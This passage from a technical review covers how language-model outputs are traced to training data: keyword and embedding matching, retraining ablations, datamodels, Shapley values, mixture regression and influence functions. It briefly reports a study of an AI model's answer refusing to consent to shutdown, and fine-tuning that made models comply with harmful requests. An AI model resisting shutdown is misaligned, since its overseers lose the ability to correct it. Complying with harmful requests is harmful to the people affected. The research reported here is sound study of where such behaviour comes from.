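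The researchers also disguised the questions, for example by swapping content words for unrelated ones (obfuscated) or by asking them in a roundabout way (indirect). The table gives the percentage of questions for which a valid source appeared in the top ten.

| Method and search text | Qwen3-8B, plain | Qwen3-8B, obfuscated | Qwen3-8B, indirect | Llama-3.1-8B, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash, answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
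| MinHash, question and answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned embedding | 17.4 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 16.9 |
| SBERT-MiniLM, answer | 28.4 | 40.6 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| SBERT-MiniLM, question and answer | 39.7 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| SBERT-MPNet, answer | 25.5 | 36.3 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| SBERT-MPNet, question and answer | 38.1 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 29.1 |
| BGE, answer | 30.8 | 43.0 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| BGE, question and answer | 43.1 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 33.3 |
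| Contriever, answer | 32.4 | 42.8 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Contriever, question and answer | 30.1 | 22.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| SteerFuse | 76.4 | 30.1 | 20.1 | 57.8 |
| ScoringModel | 78.1 | 53.9 | 21.6 | 76.7 |

MinHash estimates the proportion of wording that two texts share, while SBERT, BGE and Contriever are embedding models. Including the question usually helped when the question was plain, but hurt when its wording was misleading. The researchers also developed two methods of their own, SteerFuse and ScoringModel. SteerFuse combines SBERT with a comparison of the answer and the model's internal activity as it reads each document. ScoringModel is a ranker trained on answers whose sources are known, with anti-documents as examples of wrong sources. ScoringModel averaged 52.2 per cent across all nine models and five kinds of question. The best of the other eleven methods, chosen separately for each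 model and kind of question, averaged 37.3 per cent.

MinHash's near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well keyword search works. A five-word answer makes up only about 1 per cent of a 500-word article, so they overlap little even when the article contains the whole answer. The eleven methods did not include BM25, which does not have this problem. The top-ten measure is also lenient, because a method succeeds even if it ranks the anti-document first and the real source second. When only the first result counted, BGE with question and answer fell from 43.1 to 12.5 per cent on plain questions to Qwen3-8B, and ScoringModel fell from 78.1 to 59.5. ScoringModel also needs answers with known sources, which an investigator working with an ordinary corpus does not have.

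### What a match establishes

A match in the training corpus corroborates the answer and shows that the text was available to the model, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier likewise say that a high rank does not definitively establish causation.

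In one OLMoTrace example, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and one line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in its post-training data. The model may have memorized the line, but a model that had learned the general formula would write the same thing.

Even FakeWiki can trace the facts only to a group of documents. The facts appear only in versions of the article, so the models must have learned them from at least one version. But the models trained on several versions that state the same facts, so removing one might change nothing, as with two identical pages.

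### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

*TRAK* (2023) had already shown a gap between passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer. It used FTRACE-TREX, a 2022 benchmark in which a model trains on encyclopedia abstracts and a tracing method has to find the ones that state each newly learned fact. BM25 found far more of these than TRAK, a gradient-based method. But according to Yu and colleagues, retraining without the abstracts TRAK chose lowered accuracy more than retraining without those BM25 chose.

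In 2024, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* gave a finished model one more training step on a single retrieved text and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, and texts chosen by the researchers' gradient-based method raised it by 0.90. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked text was about a professor in California with the same first name, which alone makes an Ethiopian city a good guess. However, the test favours gradient methods, because a gradient predicts the effect of such a training step. It also measures the effect of adding a text at the end of training, not of removing one.

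In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reported a removal test on FTRACE-TREX. They took 50 facts that a model with 300 million weights had learned in fine-tuning, removed the 11,522 training examples labelled as stating those facts, and retrained. They then did the same with 11,522 examples selected with each tracing method. A model retrained with nothing removed got about 86 per cent of the 50 facts right.

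| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Plain gradient comparison | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, with a different loss and scoring | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

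Removing the examples EK-FAC chose did more damage than removing every example labelled as stating the facts, even though most of EK-FAC's choices did not state them. The last column suggests this is because EK-FAC also picked out examples that teach the form of an answer, such as what kind of word completes a sentence about a birthplace, so removing them affected similar facts too. The plain gradient comparison did no better than the labels, so a method that uses gradients will not necessarily find influential text. The test covers one small model, and some unlabelled examples may also imply the facts.

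In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained from scratch. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text after removing every sentence that named both parts of a test fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many sentences that named only one. Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

That small net change is the difference between larger losses and gains. The second model got 261 facts wrong that the first got right, about two fifths of the total, but it also got some right that the first got wrong. For instance, after Warsaw was removed from the text, it no longer competed with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders.

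The researchers then used an influence method to rank the training sentences behind facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten sentences ranked highest for each fact, 66 per cent named only one part of it and 19 per cent named both parts. Nobody tested these estimates of influence by removing the sentences, and the scoring may have favoured short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

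A search for sentences that name both parts of a fact can also miss text that conveys it. One sentence may name a person and the next give "her" birthplace. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text and tried to keep certain facts out. The model scored 30.1 per cent on one measure of fact retrieval when every sentence naming both parts was removed, and 24.4 when every sentence naming the subject was removed. The second score is about the same as the English model's 24.1. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents found by shared terms or by search, then repeated that part of pretraining. They concluded that neither way of finding documents fully explains what a model knows.

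The gap probably depends on how easily a model can guess the fact. A model can infer a likely place of death from a name, but not the value that an invented function returns. For arbitrary facts with few sources, the matching documents are therefore much more likely to have caused the output.

### Where matching is enough

Matching is fast and works at scales that other methods struggle to reach. On 500 documents, Yu and colleagues needed 2.9 hours of GPU time for EK-FAC and a few seconds on a CPU for BM25. The stored gradients in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* took up 87 TB for a corpus of 160 billion tokens. OLMoTrace's index covers nearly thirty times as much text and fits on 40 TB of disks.

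People can also check the result. When OLMoTrace highlights a claim about the Space Needle, a user can open the matching document, read the passage in context and often follow a link to the original web page. Readers cannot check an influence score this way, because they cannot tell from a page about a Californian professor whether it affected an answer about Addis Ababa.

For some questions, a match is most of what a person needs. Someone investigating copying wants to know whether the output repeats a text and whether that text was in the training data. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution could help users avoid plagiarism and judge whether a source is trustworthy, and that creators need it to build a reputation. None of these uses requires proof that the answer would have been different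 without the source. However, the researchers note that string matching may work for some facts but not for style in creative writing. It is even less useful for traits that training data can pass on without any visible sign of them.

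## Retraining on changed data

Matching can show that a text was available to a model. To find out whether the text affected the model's behaviour, an investigator can retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Developers call this a source ablation when they remove a whole source, such as code or news.

In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) ran a data ablation on a pretraining corpus of 211 billion tokens. At a scale of 100 billion tokens, they trained one model on the full mixture, one without the web text, and one without the instruction data, which consists largely of questions with worked answers, many of them mathematical.

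| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Without web text | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Without instruction data | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The mathematics score fell sharply without the instruction data but only slightly without web text. The last column shows that the model followed instructions slightly better without the instruction data. This could mean that the data did some harm or that the two training runs differed by chance, and it is impossible to tell which with only one model trained on each mixture.

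### Tokens and shares

Removing a source from the training data also changes either the length of training or the amount of other data. Suppose a developer trains on 60 billion tokens of web text, 30 billion of code and 10 billion of mathematics. If training without code stops after 70 billion tokens, the new model may do worse because it trained for less time. The developer can keep the total at 100 billion by replacing the code with other data, but the ablation then compares code with its replacement. If the other sources are scaled up in proportion, to about 86 billion and 14 billion, the mathematics score might rise because the model saw 43 per cent more mathematics. Filling the gap with web text alone avoids that, but the experiment then measures the effect of code relative to more web text.

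*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights on several streams of data, one of which made up about 70 per cent of the total. The effect of removing this stream depended on whether the comparison matched the number of updates or the number of passes through the data. With equal passes, every score fell. With equal updates, the model without the stream trained for about 3.5 times as many steps as it had with equal passes, and it caught up on some tests but not on the main ones.

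Developers also test sources by adding them instead of removing them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training small models on a mixture of half the previous large run's data mixture and half the source under test. Such a large share makes an effect easier to see, but a source that will supply 1 per cent of the final mixture may have a different effect at 50 per cent.

### Seed noise and the number of runs

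Two runs on identical data also give different scores. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the effect of the source, a standard rule of thumb for the number of runs needed on each side is

n ≈ 16·(s/d)²

This gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

*ReScraper* (2026) reports results for a model with 400 million weights, trained five times on each of two cleaned web corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The gap of 0.012 is about five times its standard error, so five runs per corpus were plenty. If removing a small source changed the score by only 0.0025, about a fifth as much, the rule with s at 0.0037 would give 35 runs on each side, or 70 in total.

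The noise between seeds can be larger than any effect a developer wants to measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-weight model three times, each with a different seed. The spread in results exceeded the effect of every data or recipe change the researchers had tried. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds on each side of a comparison, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

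Using the same seed for the baseline and ablated runs only partly reduces the noise in comparing them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Fixing either one removed little of the noise, although each figure comes from only five runs. An ablation can reuse the starting weights, but removing a data source changes which examples the model sees at each step, unless the removed examples stay in place with zero weight in the loss.

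### Datamodels

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each run provides information about only one example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead trained each model on a random subset of the data, so that every run provided some information about every example. They then fitted a linear function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on:

f̂(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ·1ᵢ(S)

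Here S is the subset, and 1ᵢ(S) is 1 if example i is in it and 0 if not. The weight θᵢ is the example's score. For image classifiers, the output was the margin by which the correct class beat its strongest rival. The researchers chose the weights that minimize

average of (f̂(S) − f(S))² + λ·Σ|θᵢ|

where f(S) is the observed output. The λ term pushes many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training images have no bearing on a given prediction.

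The researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, so each image was in the training data of about half the models. Training one model took 17 seconds on an A100 GPU. A machine with eight of these GPUs could train 40,000 models a day and finish the whole set in about a week. The researchers reused the same models for every test image, since each new image needs only a new regression. Including models trained on other subset sizes and on a second dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million models.

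On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of retrained models. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen by their scores (0.4 per cent of the training set) made retrained models misclassify the test image. An input-output method can therefore score single examples, given enough training runs. The scores describe the average behaviour of models trained with the same procedure, not the behaviour of any particular model.

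If a language model takes one day to train, 300,000 runs would take over 800 years of machine time. Researchers who apply the idea to large models therefore usually estimate the weights in other ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), for example, used the gradient-based method TRAK.

Another limitation is that the linear form gives an example the same effect whatever else is in the subset, as *DsDm* (2024) points out. In the case of the two identical pages, page A matters only when page B is absent, so A's weight depends on how often B is included. The weight is 0.5 if each page is present in half of the runs and 0.1 if each is present in 90 per cent of them. With random halves, the fitted function predicts scores of 0.25 with neither page, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the true scores are 0, 1 and 1. The high correlation on images therefore may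 not carry over to web text, where copies are common.

### Data Shapley

Data Shapley avoids choosing one subset size by averaging over all of them. Ghorbani and Zou define the value of example i in a dataset D of n examples as

φᵢ = C·Σ (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)) / (n−1 choose |S|)

V(S) is the performance of a model trained on subset S, and the sum runs over every subset that leaves out i. The divisor is the number of these subsets that are the same size as S, so each subset size counts equally. With C set to 1/n, the examples' values add up to the gain from training on the whole dataset.

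The formula gives each of the two identical pages its half share. Page A adds 1 to the empty set and 0 to the set that already contains B, so its value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three conditions, one of which is that examples with identical effects must receive equal value.

Computing the exact value requires training a model on every subset of the data. Each example can be in or out, so n examples have 2ⁿ subsets, and each additional example doubles the number of models. Ten examples require 1,024 models, twenty require about a million, and 300 require about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

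Ghorbani and Zou approximate the Shapley value by adding the examples one at a time in random order and recording how much each improves the model's score. They repeat this with new orders and average the results. To save time, they stop each pass when the remaining examples can no longer change the score much, but a single pass can still take up to n training runs. The extra computation helped in their test on mislabelled examples. Inspecting examples by Shapley value found the mislabelled ones early for all three models they tried, while using leave-one-out scores did little better than random inspection for two of the three.

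The method can also assign a value to a whole data source. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to medical records from 22 British health centres and found that Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Older people were generally more likely to have a diagnosis, but in Nottingham's records the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that this explains the negative value.

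For a language model, much of a source's Shapley value would come from models trained on very small subsets, such as code alone, which nobody would deploy. A developer who wants to know what code adds to a mixture that already contains everything else will learn more from an ordinary ablation.

### Regression on mixtures

A developer can avoid most of the subsets by assuming that performance changes smoothly with each source's share of the data. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the usual procedure, which they used in developing Olmo 3:

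1. Train many small models, called proxies, on different mixtures.
2. Fit a function that predicts benchmark performance from the shares of the sources.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted performance.

Developers mostly want the mixture from the last step, but the fitted function is also a form of attribution. For example, it predicts how mathematics scores would change if code rose from 10 to 15 per cent of the training data. Since the shares must add up to 100 per cent, the prediction also depends on which other sources shrink.

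Chen and colleagues found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Their standard design uses 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, so 24 topics take 75 runs, whereas exact Shapley values would require training on about 17 million subsets. They also found that the kind of function that predicts best depends on the number of runs, which helps explain why earlier papers each recommended a different kind.

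### From small models to large ones

The proxies are useful only if large models respond to data in the same way, which they often do in broad comparisons. Chen and colleagues trained small models and models with 1 billion weights on the same mixtures. The rank correlation of their performance was above 0.89 for proxies with at least 15 million weights, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. Khaddaj and colleagues compared models with 57 million and 760 million weights on ten training sets. Their losses generally rose and fell together, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest proxies in the study, with 40 million weights, were less reliable on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. At a larger scale, *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-weight model also beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-weight model.

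Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small models' results would lead a developer to the better training corpus for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three seeds. Comparing the results of models with 150 million weights identified the better of two corpora for a 1-billion-weight model about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. For programming, small models almost never produced a correct answer, but the probability they gave to one still predicted the better corpus about 80 per cent of the time. This did not work for mathematics, where the small models' results were close to useless for predicting the large models' accuracy.

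Two causes of failure are now fairly well understood. One is the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on a web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which was better. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

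change in test loss ≈ −η·a + (η²/2)·b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training and test gradients align, and b measures the effect of curvature. Suppose one dataset has a = 3 and b = 20, and another has a = 2 and b = 4. The first dataset lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (0.029 versus 0.020), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.2 (0.32 versus 0.20).

Wang and colleagues recommend training the proxies with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between their small model and individually tuned 1-billion-weight models then rose above 0.95.

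The other cause is repetition. A source of 100 million tokens that makes up a tenth of the mixture appears once in a run of 1 billion tokens, but 16 times in a run of 16 billion. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the best share of each for a model with 1.17 billion weights. A test run one sixteenth as long as the full run missed the best share by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the sources to one sixteenth of their size, so that the articles repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. But for a model with 30 million weights, the same correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

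Even without these problems, the best mixture can change with model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a function fitted only to small runs. It predicted a different best mixture for a model with 700 million weights than for one with 200 million, and the mixture predicted for the larger model did perform better at that size. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that ranking mixtures by the loss of models with 70 million weights worked well for one kind of text, but much less well when the ranking had to hold for three broader averages at once.

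Small models provide good evidence about which of two corpora is better overall, but weaker evidence about exact data proportions. They are least useful for tracing a behaviour that appears only in large models, and most of these comparisons use models with no more than one or two billion parameters.

### Removing a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger removal experiment to test whether a model would lack knowledge related to biological weapons if its training data contained little text on the subject. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialist material. They trained one model on all of this data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from specialist biology papers.

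The filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the first phase and 9.36 per cent in the second. The filtered model trained on its remaining data slightly more than once to keep the token budget equal.

The standard test of the effect, WMDP-Bio, has four answers per question, and always choosing the longest gives 46 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored at about chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning were not noticeably worse.

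A low score could mean that a model has learned the material but does not show it. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted learning the material much better than models that had trained on everything and then been treated to suppress it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid the suppression, but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is strong evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the material. They could still use it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had not removed their ability to understand it.

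The effect was much clearer than when Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about particular facts, probably because a keyword filter for a whole subject also removes paraphrases, background material and indirect references. But many of the removed documents covered harmless biology, and the comparison cannot show which documents supplied the knowledge.

### The route to the behaviour

Apart from seed noise, retraining gives the true counterfactual effect of the chosen unit under the chosen replacement, even when the unit is an entire training stage. It requires no assumptions about how training works, but it does not show how the effect came about.

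In the ablation by Nguyen and colleagues, the instruction data clearly caused most of the model's success at school mathematics. That data included the benchmark's own training questions and millions of other worked problems. The model may have learned to reason through a problem, or it may have learned how this benchmark phrases its questions and expects its answers. The instruction data may also have enabled the model to use mathematics it had picked up from other sources. Removing the data would lower the score in all three cases, so the ablation can't distinguish between them. The final scores also don't show whether the model learned to solve the problems early in training or only near the end.

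## Estimating influence from the finished model

Developers cannot retrain a large language model once for every document they suspect. Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus on one saved copy of the model. Most methods for tracing the behaviour of large models to single documents are versions of one formula and differ mainly in what they leave out to make the computation feasible.

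### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N)·Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to new weights θ(ε), which minimize J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε·∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

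H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If f is the behaviour under study, such as the loss on a particular answer (the query), the chain rule gives

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/N, so the estimated effect of removal is (1/N)·∇fᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L.

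The last factor, the example's gradient, is the example's push on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, taking into account how much the rest of the data resists it. The query gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in behaviour.

The inverse Hessian, the middle factor, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (10, 0) and document B has (0, 1). A plain inner product scores A at 10 and B at 1. With the inverse Hessian, A scores 10/100 = 0.1 and B still scores 1. A's score falls because changing the first weight would sharply raise the loss on other examples, so A can shift that weight only slightly.

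The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight. Suppose the data are ten numbers with an average of 50, one of which is 95, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from the weight. The best weight is then the average, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for 95 is 50 − 95 = −45, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the weight by −45/10 = −4.5. The other nine numbers average 45, so the true change is −5. The estimate is too small because the formula assumes that the model's weight keeps changing at its initial rate as the contribution of 95 to the loss falls to zero. With a million numbers, the gap would be negligible.

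This derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has converged to that point. Neither assumption holds for language models, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well and developers stop training before it converges. The Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined in these conditions.

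### Making it affordable

Even a well-behaved Hessian would be far too large, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Researchers therefore replace it with a smaller approximation that always has an inverse, though each approximation loses some information.

**Damping** adds a constant λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal, so a direction with curvature c gets a factor of 1/(c + λ) instead of 1/c. With λ at 0.1, the factor for a curvature of 10 barely changes, from 0.1 to 0.099, but the factor for a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 10. Damping discards most of the influence along flat directions. Deng and colleagues point out that λ is hard to choose without a known right answer, and that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate.

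**The Gauss-Newton matrix** approximates the Hessian as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the weights, keeping only the curvature from the loss as a function of those outputs. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), this discards the part of the Hessian that can be negative. With damping added, the matrix always has an inverse.

**EK-FAC** approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix in a form small enough to invert. Earlier methods estimated the inverse iteratively, often taking thousands of steps per query, and each step took at least as much computation as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) fitted the EK-FAC approximation once and reused it for every query. EK-FAC builds on K-FAC, an older method that ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a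 layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. Each layer's matrix then becomes a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million in total.

EK-FAC keeps the principal directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the scale of each by measuring again how much the gradients vary along it. Grosse and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, so their scores omit any influence that passes through those weights.

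**TRAK** compresses the gradients by random projection and then inverts a small matrix built from the results. If φ is a projected gradient and Φ contains those of all the training examples, then

score = φ(query)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(example) · q

where q is one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's correct answer. The method treats the model as a logistic regression on its gradients. As Khaddaj and colleagues explain, it drops a weighting matrix and a denominator from the exact formula, because TRAK's developers found that neither made the scores more predictive. It can also average the results over several trained models.

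The projection itself introduces more error. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses this error mathematically in a simplified setting. Compressing d numbers to k can shrink a real influence in proportion to k/d, while the bound on an unrelated example's score shrinks only with the square root of k/d. At k/d = 1/10,000, a real influence could become 10,000 times smaller while that bound becomes only 100 times smaller, so a projection that is too short can make influential examples hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones.

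**TrackStar**, the gradient method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, corrects the gradients before compressing them:

G = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L / √V)

V is the optimizer's running estimate of each weight's squared gradient. Dividing by its square root stops a few weights with very large gradients from dominating. P is the random projection to 65,536 numbers. R approximates the remaining curvature from the projected gradients of the training examples and the queries. Including the queries downweights whatever they all share, such as the template "is located in the following country". The method then scales every G to length 1 and takes inner products.

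Scaling to length 1 prevents texts with large gradients from ranking at the top for every query, but it discards the size of the influence, so the score can rank documents but can't estimate how much each one mattered. The scaling also raises the scores of very short texts, which probably explains the fragments that Sindlinger and colleagues found.

These details can decide whether a method works at all. In the TrackStar paper's tests, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with about 300 distractors per question, but only 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences. The paper attributes the drop largely to TRAK's use of a margin instead of the loss and to its lack of scaling.

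**LESS** applies similar corrections to select fine-tuning data. A developer averages the gradients of a few examples of a desired skill and picks the training examples whose gradients point in the same direction. Quirke and colleagues classify LESS as a single-checkpoint method, although its software can store gradients from several checkpoints.

### What influences a large model

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights, searching at least 10 million training sequences for most queries. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences only shared words with the answer, as in a news report about a coalition government with no right "to continue existing". The top sequence for the largest model was a science-fiction scene with the computer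 Hal, and another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, so the sequences shared the answer's theme.

On the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But for the eight queries the researchers plotted, no single sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by as much as 1, so the model had apparently learned these answers from many texts together. Role-playing answers drew mainly on descriptions of similar behaviour, which the researchers took as a sign of imitation rather than planning.

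They also found, surprisingly, that a training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to examine whether models retrieve the answers to mathematical problems or work them out. It scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The table shows how often at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer.

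| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions were influenced by separate sets of documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents and were not looking up answers.

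The researchers ranked only a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained the answer to a step but did not rank in the top 500. This is good evidence against simple lookup for easy arithmetic, but it doesn't extend to problems that a model has seen many times.

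### Tests on grammar

More recent studies have checked whether high-scoring text affects the model's behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues also ran their removal experiment on grammatical constructions, and tested whether the removed sentences had high influence scores. For "there are few cars" and similar phrases, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, while BM25 found them every time. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model to match a pronoun to its subject.

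Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested that kind of sentence by retraining. They trained five models of 67 million weights each on Wikipedia text and scored every training sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and retrained from the same starting weights.

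Accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. This held for every phenomenon and all five models. Removing a phenomenon's own sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's sentences lowered it by only 0.3. The largest falls came in phenomena that the models had barely learned, so they deserve less weight than the consistent pattern.

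### Criticisms and replies

In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of retraining and found that the match depended heavily on a network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay and the choice of test example. They called the estimates "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied by splitting the mismatch into five parts:

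- Retraining starts from fresh random weights, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to where they are.
- Retraining can change a model that had not converged simply by training it for longer, whatever data is missing.
- The formula extends a straight line.
- Software only approximates the inverse.

The last two are errors in the calculation, and in most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the rest. The other three arise because leave-one-out retraining and the influence score answer different questions. Bae and colleagues showed that the score closely matches a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it exactly, one would start from the finished weights θˢ and minimize

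(average shift in the model's predictions) + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

The result is the finished model with one example given more or less weight and everything else changed as little as possible. This differs from the model that training without the example would have produced.

This answers the objection that the scores are arbitrary. The new quantity suits a developer who wants to find mislabelled examples or the texts that support an answer, but it is less useful for working out whether the model would have acquired a trait at all. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training, and they validated EK-FAC only against this quantity, not against retraining.

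In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raised a more practical doubt. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. With 230 harmless examples, Llama-2 complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. But the best of three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first only 7.3 per cent of the time on Llama-2. Comparing the model's internal activity on the training and test texts did so 97.7 per cent of the time.

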